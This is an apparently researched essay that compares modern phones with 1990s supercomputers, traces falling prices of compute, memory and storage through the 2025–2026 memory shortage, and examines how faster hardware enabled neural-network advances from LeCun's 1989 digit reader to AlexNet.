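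Even a fairly small job can heat a phone. In *iOS as Acceleration* (2025), an iPhone 11 Pro trained part of an image network with only 162 MB of weights. The phone's temperature warning rose around the 13th batch of examples and again around the 17th, after which each batch took a couple of hundred milliseconds longer. *Accelerating Mobile Inference through Fine-Grained CPU-GPU Co-Execution* (2025) avoided the problem by attaching an external fan to the back of each phone, which gives steadier measurements but doesn't reflect normal use. Apple has since added a vapour chamber to spread the heat, and claims up to 40 per cent better sustained performance (*iPhone 17 Pro*).

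In these tests, heat reduced a phone's speed by less than half. That loss matters when the phone's result is close to that of a machine that could run all day, but it accounts for little of a thousandfold gap.

### Memory and the size of the problem

The CM-5's matrix had 52,224 rows and as many columns, or 2.73 billion numbers, which take up 21.8 GB at eight bytes each. The newest iPhone has 12 GB of memory, according to Notebookcheck, so it could hold little more than half the matrix even with nothing else running. heise online's *First benchmarks* describes an Android test phone from the chip maker Qualcomm that has 24 GB, so the matrix would fit, with about 2 GB left for the operating system and everything else. Qualcomm uses that device for its own development and does not sell it as an ordinary phone.

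Most current phones still have less memory than the leading machine of 1993 used in a single calculation. Switching to 32-bit numbers would shrink the matrix to 10.9 GB, which would nearly fit in an iPhone's memory, but the answer would be less accurate.

Longbottom's version of Linpack has the opposite problem. Its matrix takes up only 80 kilobytes, and his phone solves the equations in about a third of a millisecond. He warns that the test has too many overheads for a machine to approach its maximum speed. The Cray-1 of the 1970s scored only 27 million FLOP/s on it, out of a possible 160 million. A CM-5 would have fallen even further short of its maximum, because each of its 1,024 processors would have had only about ten of the matrix's numbers to work on. Comparing the phone's result on this test with the CM-5's on a huge one therefore understates the phone's relative speed. The phone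 was 74 times as fast as the Cray-1 on the same small test.

A fairer comparison would use a problem that suits both machines. TOP500 also records that the CM-5 ran at half its best speed, about 30 GFLOP/s, on a problem of 24,064 equations. That matrix needs 4.6 GB, which fits in a 12 GB phone, and the CM-5 would have taken a little over five minutes to solve it. To be faster, a phone would have to sustain a higher rate in 64-bit arithmetic for up to five minutes. The M4 Pro's 501 GFLOP/s suggests that a current iPhone could do this easily, even after losing 41.5 per cent of its speed to heat. This remains an inference, because the Geekbench (2026) entry for the iPhone 17 Pro lists matrix instructions for 8-bit and 32-bit numbers but none for 64-bit numbers. Without them, the phone would have to use its ordinary arithmetic units, which are slower.

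### Bandwidth

A former Cray employee who commented on the Hackaday article thought the comparison missed the point of the Cray-2, whose designers had put most of their effort into its memory. The commenter quoted the machine's manual, which gives a memory bandwidth of 64 gigabits a second, or 8 GB/s. At 1.9 GFLOP/s, that is about four bytes for every floating-point operation.

Longbottom's results show how far a phone is from that balance. His phone reached 35.7 GFLOP/s when it performed 32 operations on each number it fetched. With two operations per number, on a list too long for the small fast memory beside the processor, it reached only 2.4 GFLOP/s. It read four bytes and wrote four back for each number, so it was moving roughly 10 GB/s. On this measure, a mid-priced phone of 2021 was only slightly ahead of a supercomputer from 1985. Extra threads slowed the phone, which reached 3.0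 GFLOP/s on the same list with a single thread.

Better chips have more bandwidth, but their arithmetic has grown faster. Apple's neural engine, which the company puts in both Macs and phones, sustains about 85 GB/s according to *Apple Neural Engine*. To reach its top speed it has to perform 141 operations for each byte that it reads, whereas the Cray-2 needed only one operation for every four bytes. The same limit appears in a Geekbench entry for a laptop with the A18 Pro. Going from one core to all six raised its score for 64-bit matrix multiplication 2.7-fold, but its memory score by only 5 per cent. (The program ran through emulation, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to the chip's speed.)

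The CM-5 probably had more total bandwidth than a current phone. It spread its memory over 1,024 processors that could all read at once. To reach 85 GB/s together, each would have needed to read fewer than three bytes per tick of its slow clock. The commenter suspected that some programs might still run about as well on a Cray-2 as on a phone's processor. The most likely candidates are programs that do very little arithmetic on a lot of data, and a neural network that handles one example at a time nearly fits that description.

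### Storage, power and price

The phone has the advantage in storage. Apple's *iPhone 17 Pro Technical Specifications* lists 256 GB for the smallest version and 2 TB for the largest Pro Max. The 256 GB version could hold eleven copies of the CM-5's matrix. A program could work around the phone's shortage of memory by loading the matrix from storage one block at a time, but it would spend much of its time waiting for data.

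The difference in power is greater than the usual comparison suggests. BGR compares the Cray-2's 150 to 200 kilowatts with 40 watts for an iPhone, but 40 watts is the rate at which the phone charges. A Hackaday reader estimates that the chip itself draws about 10 watts in bursts and 4 watts in longer use. The Cray-2 used at least 15,000 times as much power as a chip drawing 10 watts. It achieved at most about 13,000 FLOP/s per watt, while the A19 Pro's graphics chip achieves nearly 16 billion on the Fourier transform, more than a million times as many. Allowing a factor of four for the phone's lower precision would still leave a ratio of about 300,000. The early TOP500 entries for the CM-5 don't include power, so efficiency can't be calculated the same way for that 1993 machine.

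Prices are harder to establish. The $32 million figure for the Cray-2, which Fortune repeated, comes from WebpageFX, a marketing company. Longbottom's figure of $7 million for a Cray-1 in 1978 is a better starting point, because he worked on the purchase of such machines. The A18 Pro now powers a laptop that costs $599, according to PC Gamer. The price of one Cray-1 would cover more than 11,000 of these laptops, before adjusting for inflation.

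### The strongest defensible comparison

A high-end phone of 2025 or 2026 is probably tens of times as fast as the best supercomputer of 1993 at the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. The 4.8 trillion FLOP/s measured on Apple's neural engine is 80 times the CM-5's Linpack speed and 37 times its peak, although the engine's speed varies between Apple chips. The phone is probably also faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that the CM-5's owners bought it for, but by a smaller factor. If an iPhone's matrix unit matches the M4 Pro's, its 64-bit peak is about four times the CM-5's and twice that of the Numerical Wind Tunnel.

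The phone does this on a few watts and costs a tiny fraction of what a supercomputer did. It has more than enough storage for the problem the CM-5 solved to set its record, but usually too little memory. Its memory bandwidth is probably also lower than the CM-5's.

None of these figures supports the Daily Star's claim that phones are "thousands of times more powerful" than the best supercomputers of the early 1990s. A phone would have to sustain about 119 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic to be even 2,000 times as fast as the CM-5 on Linpack. The ratio of a thousand comes from comparing a phone with the Cray-2, which is eight years older than the CM-5, and it divides the phone's estimated peak speed, presumably at 32 bits, by the Cray-2's peak at 64 bits.

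## How cheap computing, memory and storage have become

Since 1990, computing speed has become millions of times cheaper and disk space hundreds of thousands of times cheaper. Working memory is only a few thousand times cheaper, partly because its price has risen sharply since 2025. The fall in the price of computing speed accounts for less than half of the growth in AI training, because developers have increased their spending much faster than chips have become cheaper.

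### Three price series

According to HumanProgress, a website about long-run trends in living standards, one GFLOP/s cost $46.4 million in 1984 and $956 in 2000, both in 2018 dollars, and 3 cents in late 2017. If the price fell by the same percentage each year between 1984 and 2000, it was about $800,000 in 1990. Over the whole period, it fell by nearly half a year on average. Part of that fall is probably because getting a GFLOP/s required a supercomputer in 1984 but only a mass-produced chip in 2017.

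Comparisons between similar kinds of hardware show slower improvement. Epoch AI found that computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general, or grew about 1.3-fold a year, and doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning.

A newer Epoch AI analysis covers 24 AI chips, weighted by sales. Between 2023 and 2025 the average dollar spent on them bought about 49 per cent more performance each year after inflation, with a likely range of 36 to 66 per cent. The analysis measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 trillion of these a second. At 16 bits that is 88 GFLOP/s, or about 1.1 cents per GFLOP/s. This seems a small improvement on 3 cents in 2017, but most of the spending behind the newer figure went on Nvidia's data-centre chips, which have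 a high profit margin. Such figures also use peak speeds and purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that they leave out electricity and cooling.

The standard source for the price of working memory is a list by John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, that starts in 1957. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* calculates that the price of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers) fell by about 36 per cent a year up to 2018, or tenfold every five years. From 2010 the fall slowed to 15 per cent a year. A second set of prices, from the research firm Objective Analysis, shows a similar slowdown, from 33 to 12 per cent, although it may draw on the same data.

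A gigabyte of storage cost $10,000 in 1990, $10 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2010, according to a list by Ivan Smith in The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years*. The numbers are clearly rounded, but the trend is too steep for rounding to matter much. In late 2018 an 8-terabyte disk cost $199.27, by HumanProgress's account, which works out at 2.5 cents a gigabyte. (The site itself gives 1.9 cents, which does not follow from its own numbers.)

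| What the money buys | Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, cheapest available | 1984–2000 | 49% | 1.0 years |
| Computing speed, cheapest available | 2000–2017 | 46% | 1.1 years |
| Computing speed, GPUs in general | Older Epoch AI estimate | 25% | 2.5 years |
| Computing speed, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 33% | 1.7 years |
| Working memory | 1957–2018 | 36% | 1.5 years |
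| Working memory | 2010–2018 | 15% | 4.3 years |
| Disk storage | 1990–2000 | 50% | 1.0 years |
| Disk storage | 2000–2010 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| Disk storage | 2010–2018 | 16% | 4.0 years |

The disk prices are not adjusted for inflation, so their real fall was slightly faster. Small differences in yearly rates compound into large ones over a generation. From 1990 to 2017 or 2018, the price of computing speed fell about 27-million-fold and that of disk space 400,000-fold. The price of memory fell about 28,000-fold, if we apply McCallum's long-run rate up to 2010 and the slower rate afterwards.

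### Why arithmetic pulled ahead of memory

Makers of computing, memory and storage hardware all learned to fit more into the same space. AI Impacts suspects that memory prices fell because transistors became smaller and cheaper, as Moore had predicted, but it has not investigated this.

Better chip design also made arithmetic faster. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grows by 36 per cent a year, for reasons that include designs specialised for AI and better manufacturing. Shorter number formats and circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once brought further gains. A designer can speed up a chip by rearranging its transistors to suit the job, but a gigabyte of memory still needs eight billion cells. Each cell stores its bit as an electric charge in a capacitor, which must stay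 large enough to hold a readable charge, so memory cells are harder to shrink than the transistors that do arithmetic. Disk makers packed bits more densely on their platters, but every disk needs a motor and a moving arm, whatever its capacity, and these parts don't get cheaper at the same rate.

Bandwidth is harder still to improve, because engineers cannot shrink the physical connections between the processor and the memory chips as quickly as they shrink transistors. In Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the mid-2000s, 32-bit arithmetic speed has doubled about every 1.7 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. Over ten years, arithmetic speed therefore grows about 60-fold and bandwidth about eightfold. To keep the processor fully busy, a program must do at least seven times as many operations on each byte it reads as it did ten years earlier.

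Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Because of it, a phone can be far ahead of an old supercomputer in arithmetic but only roughly level with it in bandwidth. The gap also limits how fast a phone can run a language model.

The main way around the memory wall is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips right beside the processor and links them to it with thousands of short connections. HBM is difficult to make, and between 2023 and 2025 its price per gigabyte rose by about a third while ordinary memory was still getting cheaper. Memory for the chips that need the most bandwidth was therefore getting more expensive even before the shortage.

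### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The price of ordinary memory turned sharply upwards in 2025. Geerling (2025) reports in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* that a 64 GB kit he bought for $209 earlier that year cost $650 by December. Tom's Hardware tracked another kit that had once fallen to $100 and sold for $599.99 in August 2026. The cheapest 32 GB of current-generation memory cost $379 that month.

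Large manufacturers buy memory at contract prices negotiated with the memory makers. According to *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, a 2 GB memory chip cost them about $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, 5.5 times as much. The September price is $24 a gigabyte, twice that of the cheapest kit in the shops a month earlier. Retailers may still have been selling memory they had bought for less, so the contract price does not show what everyone paid. A J.P. Morgan estimate quoted by TechSpot puts the rise in memory prices from the start of 2024 at more than 400 per cent, which means they more than quintupled.

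AI data centres are the main cause of the memory shortage. The market research firm IDC estimates in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) that existing AI orders and multi-year contracts take up roughly half of memory makers' available capacity. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* reports that some cloud companies have secured supplies as far ahead as 2030 and 2031. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) worsens the shortage because each gigabyte uses more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to HBM produces less memory in total. HBM also earns the makers more. Micron, one of the three largest makers, has stopped selling memory to consumers.

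The effect on phones has been severe. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments fell by a record 22 per cent in that quarter. In its December forecast, which Mediasat summarises, IDC expects the average phone to cost $586 in 2026 and $682 in 2027, about 50 per cent more than in 2025. It expects shipments to drop from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027.

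The average overstates the change in any one model because cheap phones are dropping out of it. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Counterpoint, a rival research firm, notes in Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) that other phones keep their price but lose some memory.

These forecasts vary considerably. In May, IDC predicted that smartphone shipments would fall 13.9 per cent in 2026. It raised the figure to 16.7 per cent in August (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*) and lowered it to 14 per cent in December. For 2027, Counterpoint expects a fall of only 6 per cent, half of IDC's figure (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Smartphones Sales To Fall Again In 2027*).

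Opinions also differ on how long the shortage will last. *Trendforce*, an article in the magazine of the Swiss retailer Digitec, compares the memory makers' statements with a forecast by the research firm TrendForce. Micron's chief executive expects the market to be significantly tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. In TrendForce's main scenario, contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, as new factories open and data-centre construction slows. Digitec points out that the makers benefit from talk of scarcity when they negotiate prices. The makers are also describing the whole market, including HBM, whereas TrendForce is forecasting the price of ordinary memory. Even so, TrendForce's forecast of falling prices in 2028 is hard to reconcile with Micron's expectation of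 a tighter market.

In the short run, memory prices seem likely to keep rising, but more slowly. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a rise of between 8 and 31 per cent over 2027. Memory may still be hard to get. Industry sources told Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that they expected the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less for two or three quarters.

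### Is memory still cheap?

Memory is still very cheap by the standards of 1990, though the shortage has undone many years of progress. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculated in August 2026 that its price was back at the level of 2007, as TechSpot reports. At McCallum's long-run rate, however, the price had fallen about 2,000-fold between 1990 and 2007. The CM-5's record calculation filled 21.8 GB of memory. That much would have cost about $71 at the price Geerling first paid and about $258 at the cheapest retail price of August 2026, both tiny sums compared with the cost of a supercomputer.

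The first step of the argument from cheap hardware is therefore true of the past, but it is wrong about the present trend in memory prices. These had been falling slowly for 15 years before they rose. *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago* (Sozinov, 2026) gives an example of memory that costs more than it did a decade earlier, though DDR4 is an older type.

Even if memory prices fall in 2028, they could take years to return to their old level. At 15 per cent a year, the normal rate of decline after 2010, contract prices would take more than ten years to fall from their September 2026 level to their October 2025 level. At 36 per cent a year, they would take about four. A glut could bring them down faster, but anyone who forecasts AI progress by assuming ever cheaper memory now has to explain what would cause one.

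### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Falling prices let a developer buy more computing for the same money. A developer can also simply spend more, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that building frontier models, the most capable of their time, has become almost synonymous with large compute budgets. The two causes fit into one formula:

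training compute = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × length of the training run

The gap between peak and sustained speed has no effect on growth if it stays the same from year to year.

A common estimate is that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If the FLOP/s that a dollar buys grows 1.3 times a year, the other two factors together must grow 5 ÷ 1.3 = 3.8 times. Since growth factors multiply, each one's share comes from its logarithm:

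log 1.3 ÷ log 5 = 0.114 ÷ 0.699 = 0.16

Cheaper chips thus account for about a sixth of the growth. A developer with a fixed budget would have to wait about six years for falling prices to provide one year's growth in frontier training compute.

Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49 times a year raises the share to a quarter and shortens the wait to four years. The uncertainty in that rate puts the share between 19 and 31 per cent. The share would also be higher if training compute grew more slowly. If it grew fourfold a year, which matches the six-month doubling time Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010, the share would be 29 per cent at the newer rate.

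The two estimates measure different things, so the rise from a sixth to a quarter does not prove that chips are getting cheaper faster than before. The older estimate compares GPU models, while the newer one tracks purchases, including chips that Google and Amazon have made for themselves at close to cost. The newer estimate's three years also include one big jump. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With training compute growing fivefold a year throughout, cheaper chips would account for 4 per cent of the growth before mid-2024 and 43 per cent after.

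A longer comparison from the same analysis gives better support for the newer rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 from 2016. That is also 49 per cent a year over nine years.

Longer training runs don't change the share of compute growth that comes from cheaper chips, but they reduce the number of extra chips a developer needs. If runs became 20 per cent longer every year, spending on chips would have to grow by a factor of 2.8 a year instead of 3.4. The real saving would be smaller, because a chip that spends longer on one run is unavailable for other work, and a developer who rents chips pays for every extra day.

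Lower precision raises the share. When a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, Epoch AI's count of bit-operations stays the same, but a count of training compute in FLOP doubles. If developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over four years, they would get twice as many FLOP from the same chips, which would add 19 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Growth in FLOP/s per dollar | Share of fivefold growth due to cheapness | Growth left for budgets and longer runs |
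|---|---|---|---|
| Older rate for GPUs | 1.3 times a year | 16% | 3.8 times a year |
| Newer rate for AI chips | 1.49 times a year | 25% | 3.4 times a year |
| Newer rate, with a move to 8-bit numbers over four years | 1.77 times a year | 36% | 2.8 times a year |

This extra gain can't go on for long. Developers can halve the length of a 16-bit number only four times before a single bit is left, and accuracy would suffer well before then. Bigger budgets still account for the larger part of the growth in every row.

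Because of the shortage, recent budgets are a poor guide to how much hardware they buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 98 per cent in 2026 and a further 50 per cent in 2027. It also forecasts that memory and flash storage will take up 47 per cent of that spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, partly because they cost more. If both forecasts are right, the companies' spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power supplies, will fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's chip prices end in 2025 and so miss most of the shortage. The share due to cheaper hardware may well be lower in 2026 than the table suggests.

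A phone buyer who spends the same sum every few years benefits only from falling prices. If phone chips improved at the same rate as AI chips, the buyer would get between four and seven times as much speed for the money after five years. Over the same period, fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute in a frontier training run by about 3,100. The remaining factor of several hundred comes from larger budgets and longer runs, which do not make phones faster. AI spending affects the phone buyer only through the price of memory. A new phone that is 25 per cent faster but costs 25 per cent more offers no extra speed per dollar.

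## What old algorithms gain from newer machines

On a faster machine, an old program usually gives the same answers sooner. Its accuracy improves only if someone makes use of the time saved. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed this by using his laptop to repeat a 1989 study and then improve on it step by step.

### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional neural network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights across the whole image, so it can find the same pattern anywhere. This one had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the set, which lasted three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The trained network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, about 5 per cent.

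Karpathy rewrote the program with modern software and ran it on the main processor of a MacBook Air. Training took about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster than on the Sun. His version misread 82 test digits, or 4.1 per cent. The faster machine did not cause the small improvement. The original pictures no longer seem to exist, so Karpathy shrank pictures from MNIST, a later and larger collection of handwritten digits. He also had to guess several details that the 1989 paper leaves out.

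Even the laptop was mostly idle, averaging only 0.7 billion FLOP/s over a training run of about 64 billion FLOP. An A100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, was slower than the laptop, probably because a network this small, processing one picture at a time, uses little of such a chip's capacity. Karpathy thinks processing all the pictures together on the GPU could have made training another 100 times faster.

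He then added methods that have become standard since 1989, keeping each change as he made the next. He first had the network output a probability for each digit instead of aiming at fixed target values. The network then got every training picture right but misread 87 test digits, five more than before. This is overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples without getting better at new ones. AdamW, an update rule that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the test errors to 72. Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel to vary the examples reduced them to 43.

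For the last change, Karpathy added dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. He also used neurons that turn negative sums into zero, instead of LeCun's smooth curve. The network then made 32 mistakes.

| Version | Training pictures | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 program | 7,291 | 82 |
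| Probabilities as outputs | 7,291 | 87 |
| AdamW added | 7,291 | 72 |
| Shifted pictures added | 7,291 | 43 |
| Dropout and simpler neurons added | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 program with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the newer methods with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

The newer methods needed 80 passes through the training set instead of 23. Karpathy estimates that this would have lengthened training on the Sun from three days to almost twelve, which would have been feasible for Bell Labs. The trained network would have read digits as quickly as before.

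More data would have been harder to use in 1989. Karpathy went through the 50,000 pictures 100 times, so the network processed 5 million pictures, counting repeats, rather than 168,000. That takes 30 times as much computation and would have required about three months on the Sun workstation. He had found that using extra computation for more passes through the original pictures made little difference.

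Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He tried a tiny version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but at the same size it did worse than LeCun's network. Further gains would probably have required a larger network. He concludes that someone sent back to 1989 with his knowledge would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

### Four ways to use a faster machine

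Brundage distinguishes an AI system's speed from its level of performance. Karpathy's factor of 3,000 is entirely a gain in speed. Developers can turn speed into a higher level of performance in four main ways.

One way to use a faster machine is to train a larger network. More weights let the network pick out more patterns, but each weight adds operations to every training step. A larger network can also overfit more easily, so it usually needs more examples. If a developer increases the weights and the examples by the same factor, the computation grows by the square of that factor. A machine 3,000 times as fast therefore allows about 55 times as many of each in the same time.

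Researchers can also use more data without enlarging the network, as Karpathy did. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of examples. A fast machine can also produce some of the data by making altered copies of existing pictures.

A program usually gives the same answer on a faster machine, but one that searches for a fixed time can consider more possibilities before it answers. A chess program, for example, can look further ahead. The gain in depth is modest because a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead, by either player, multiplies the work by about 35. A 3,000-fold speedup adds a little over two such moves, or between four and five if the program skips as many pointless lines of play as possible. Sutton points out that Deep Blue won through massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding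 of the game.

Finally, faster machines let researchers run more experiments. At three days a run, one Sun could complete about 120 runs a year, while the laptop could complete 350,000. The first five versions in the table would have taken the Sun about four weeks, but they took the laptop about 15 minutes. The resulting gains are easy to credit to better algorithms alone, although researchers might not have found those algorithms without faster hardware.

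### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested how well an old algorithm, backpropagation, would work on a new machine. They trained ordinary neural networks without convolution or any of the elaborate preparation that other researchers then thought deep networks needed. An Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card ran the training about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor.

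| Middle layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | MNIST digits misread, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 44 |

The best earlier results were 39 and 40 mistakes, both from more complex methods. A difference of four digits in 10,000 could easily be luck, but matching them with such a simple method is still impressive. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the team, attributes the result mainly to the graphics card's computing power. Without the card, the best network's five days of training would have taken about six months. On a 1990s processor, which the team estimates was at least 20 times slower still, it would have taken more than ten years.

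The table also shows that accuracy depends on how researchers use the computation. The network with nine middle layers took almost as long to train as the best one but made more mistakes than a smaller network that trained in 67 hours.

The experiment also relied on varied training data, not just fast hardware. Before each pass, the computer rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training pictures, so the network rarely saw the same one twice. Other researchers had introduced the warping, which imitates small tremors of the hand, in 2003. Cireşan and colleagues say this almost endless supply of examples allowed a network with 12 million weights to learn without overfitting. They suggest that hardware progress may matter more than algorithmic progress, though they expect the best future methods to combine the two. Their result supports the narrower claim that, with a fast machine and enough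 varied pictures, backpropagation could do far more than people had believed.

### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet faced a much harder test in 2012, the ImageNet contest. Contestants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The Toronto team's error rate was 15.3 per cent and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent.

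Much of AlexNet's design was old. Backpropagation and convolution both dated from the 1980s or earlier, and Understanding AI finds few structural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. Running such networks on GPUs wasn't new either. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) had already reported doing so and setting records on several smaller image datasets. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) also mentions earlier work at Microsoft and Stanford, but describes the Toronto program as especially efficient for very large networks.

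In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the new parts and measure the effects of some of them. They consider the most important to be neurons that output zero when their summed input is negative. A small test network with these neurons reached a given level of training error six times faster than one with the older, smooth neurons. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring neurons cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network summarises neighbouring positions cut it by 0.3. Splitting the network across two GPUs allowed it to be larger, which cut the error rate by another 1.2 points.

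On the 2010 version of the contest, AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for the best published rival. The three measured changes add up to 2.7 points of that 8.7-point lead, and one of them was a way to use more hardware. Nobody can divide the rest neatly between hardware and methods, because each depended on the other. Without altered copies of the pictures, Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to use much smaller networks to avoid overfitting. Dropout also reduced overfitting, though it roughly doubled the training needed. These methods were valuable largely because they made it worthwhile to use more computation on a bigger network.

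Hinton's list of what had long been wrong with neural networks fits this history well. The two technical mistakes on it, according to the University of Waterloo lecture, were setting the starting weights badly and using the wrong kind of neuron. His estimates of the shortages in computing speed and data are also reasonable. AlexNet's two GPUs sustained about a trillion FLOP/s, roughly 4 million times the speed at which the Sun workstation had trained LeCun's network, so "millions of times too slow" is right for that pair of machines. ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures were only 165 times as many as LeCun's 7,291, but because they were larger and in colour, they contained nearly 100,000 times as many pixel values in total.

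Dean (2022) gives a similar estimate in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*. In 1990 he wrote an undergraduate thesis on training a neural network on 64 processors instead of one, convinced that this would let neural networks solve more interesting problems. The networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of that period.

### Could a supercomputer have trained AlexNet in 1993?

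Our World in Data's figure of about 470 petaFLOP for AlexNet's training agrees with the layer sizes in the original paper. One picture requires about 724 million multiplications and as many additions in the forward pass, or 1.45 billion FLOP. Training takes roughly three times as much, and the network went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times:

3 × 1.45 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

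The CM-5, the best supercomputer of 1993, would have taken 7.9 million seconds, or about three months, to train AlexNet at its Linpack speed of 59.7 GFLOP/s. The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 took five to six days, so they were only about 17 times as fast.

Three months is an optimistic estimate. AlexNet's weights fill 240 megabytes, while the CM-5's record calculation put only about 21 megabytes on each processor. Each copy of the weights would have needed the memory of a dozen or more processors, which would have spent part of their time exchanging results. The winning entry in 2012 also averaged the predictions of several networks. Training five networks like the one in this calculation would have taken 15 months, and the entry included two more that had trained on a larger set of pictures.

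Still, the arithmetic was within reach in 1993, and so was the memory. Several other things were missing.

The most obvious thing missing in 1993 was the pictures. ImageNet's creators found them through Google's image search, which did not exist then. They first planned to have Princeton students choose and label the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people around the world for small tasks, reduced the time to two years. The contest used only about a twelfth of the full collection, so students might have labelled that part in a year and a half. A determined team could have done this in 1993, but only if it had found more than a million suitable digital photographs. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the labelled data "the essential missing ingredient".

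Storing the pictures would have been expensive, but the owner of a supercomputer could have afforded it. At the size the Toronto team used, 256 pixels square with three bytes of colour per pixel, 1.2 million pictures take up 236 gigabytes. If disk prices fell steadily during the 1990s, a gigabyte cost about $1,260 in 1993, and storing the whole set would have cost about $300,000. Compression would have reduced this considerably.

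The methods were also missing, though people could have thought of them without a fast machine. Replacing a negative number with zero, for example, is easier than computing a smooth curve. But if the sixfold speedup on the small test network also applied to AlexNet, training it on the CM-5 with the older smooth-curve neurons would have taken a year and a half instead of three months. Researchers had to train many large networks to discover which small changes mattered, and at three months a run they would have had four attempts a year.

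Few AI researchers could have used a CM-5 anyway. The Unix workstations they relied on typically ran at 10 million FLOP/s, according to LeCun, which was about 6,000 times slower than the CM-5. One of these workstations would have needed almost 1,500 years to train AlexNet. When Hinton and Dean say that computers were about a million or more times too slow, they are describing the computers that researchers had. The best machine in the world was much closer to what they needed.

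There was also no good reason to spend the money. Hillis recalls that customers of Thinking Machines, the CM-5's maker, wanted its computers for finding oil and designing aircraft. Interest in neural networks was fading by the mid-1990s, and even in 2012 most computer-vision researchers believed that people had to design vision systems by hand. A laboratory would have had to give up the world's fastest computer for months, with only results on small pictures of digits to justify it. Cheap GPUs made such a commitment unnecessary, since a university group could buy two gaming cards and try.

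### The machines researchers had

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this lack of access explained much of the history of AI. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) describes a "big freeze" between 1960 and 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but AI funding fell and researchers got more computers rather than faster ones. Each AI program had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) throughout those 30 years, which he considered less than an insect's brainpower. From 1990 the figure doubled every year, and *AI's Sudden Boil* puts it at 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

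The freeze was partly a matter of priorities. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec recalls that AI programs of the early 1960s ran on supercomputers like those used by weapons scientists. When AI seemed less promising in the 1970s, its researchers had to keep using old machines, while the weapons laboratories kept buying new ones. Chess was the main exception, because big computer companies gave chess programmers access to their most powerful machines for the prestige.

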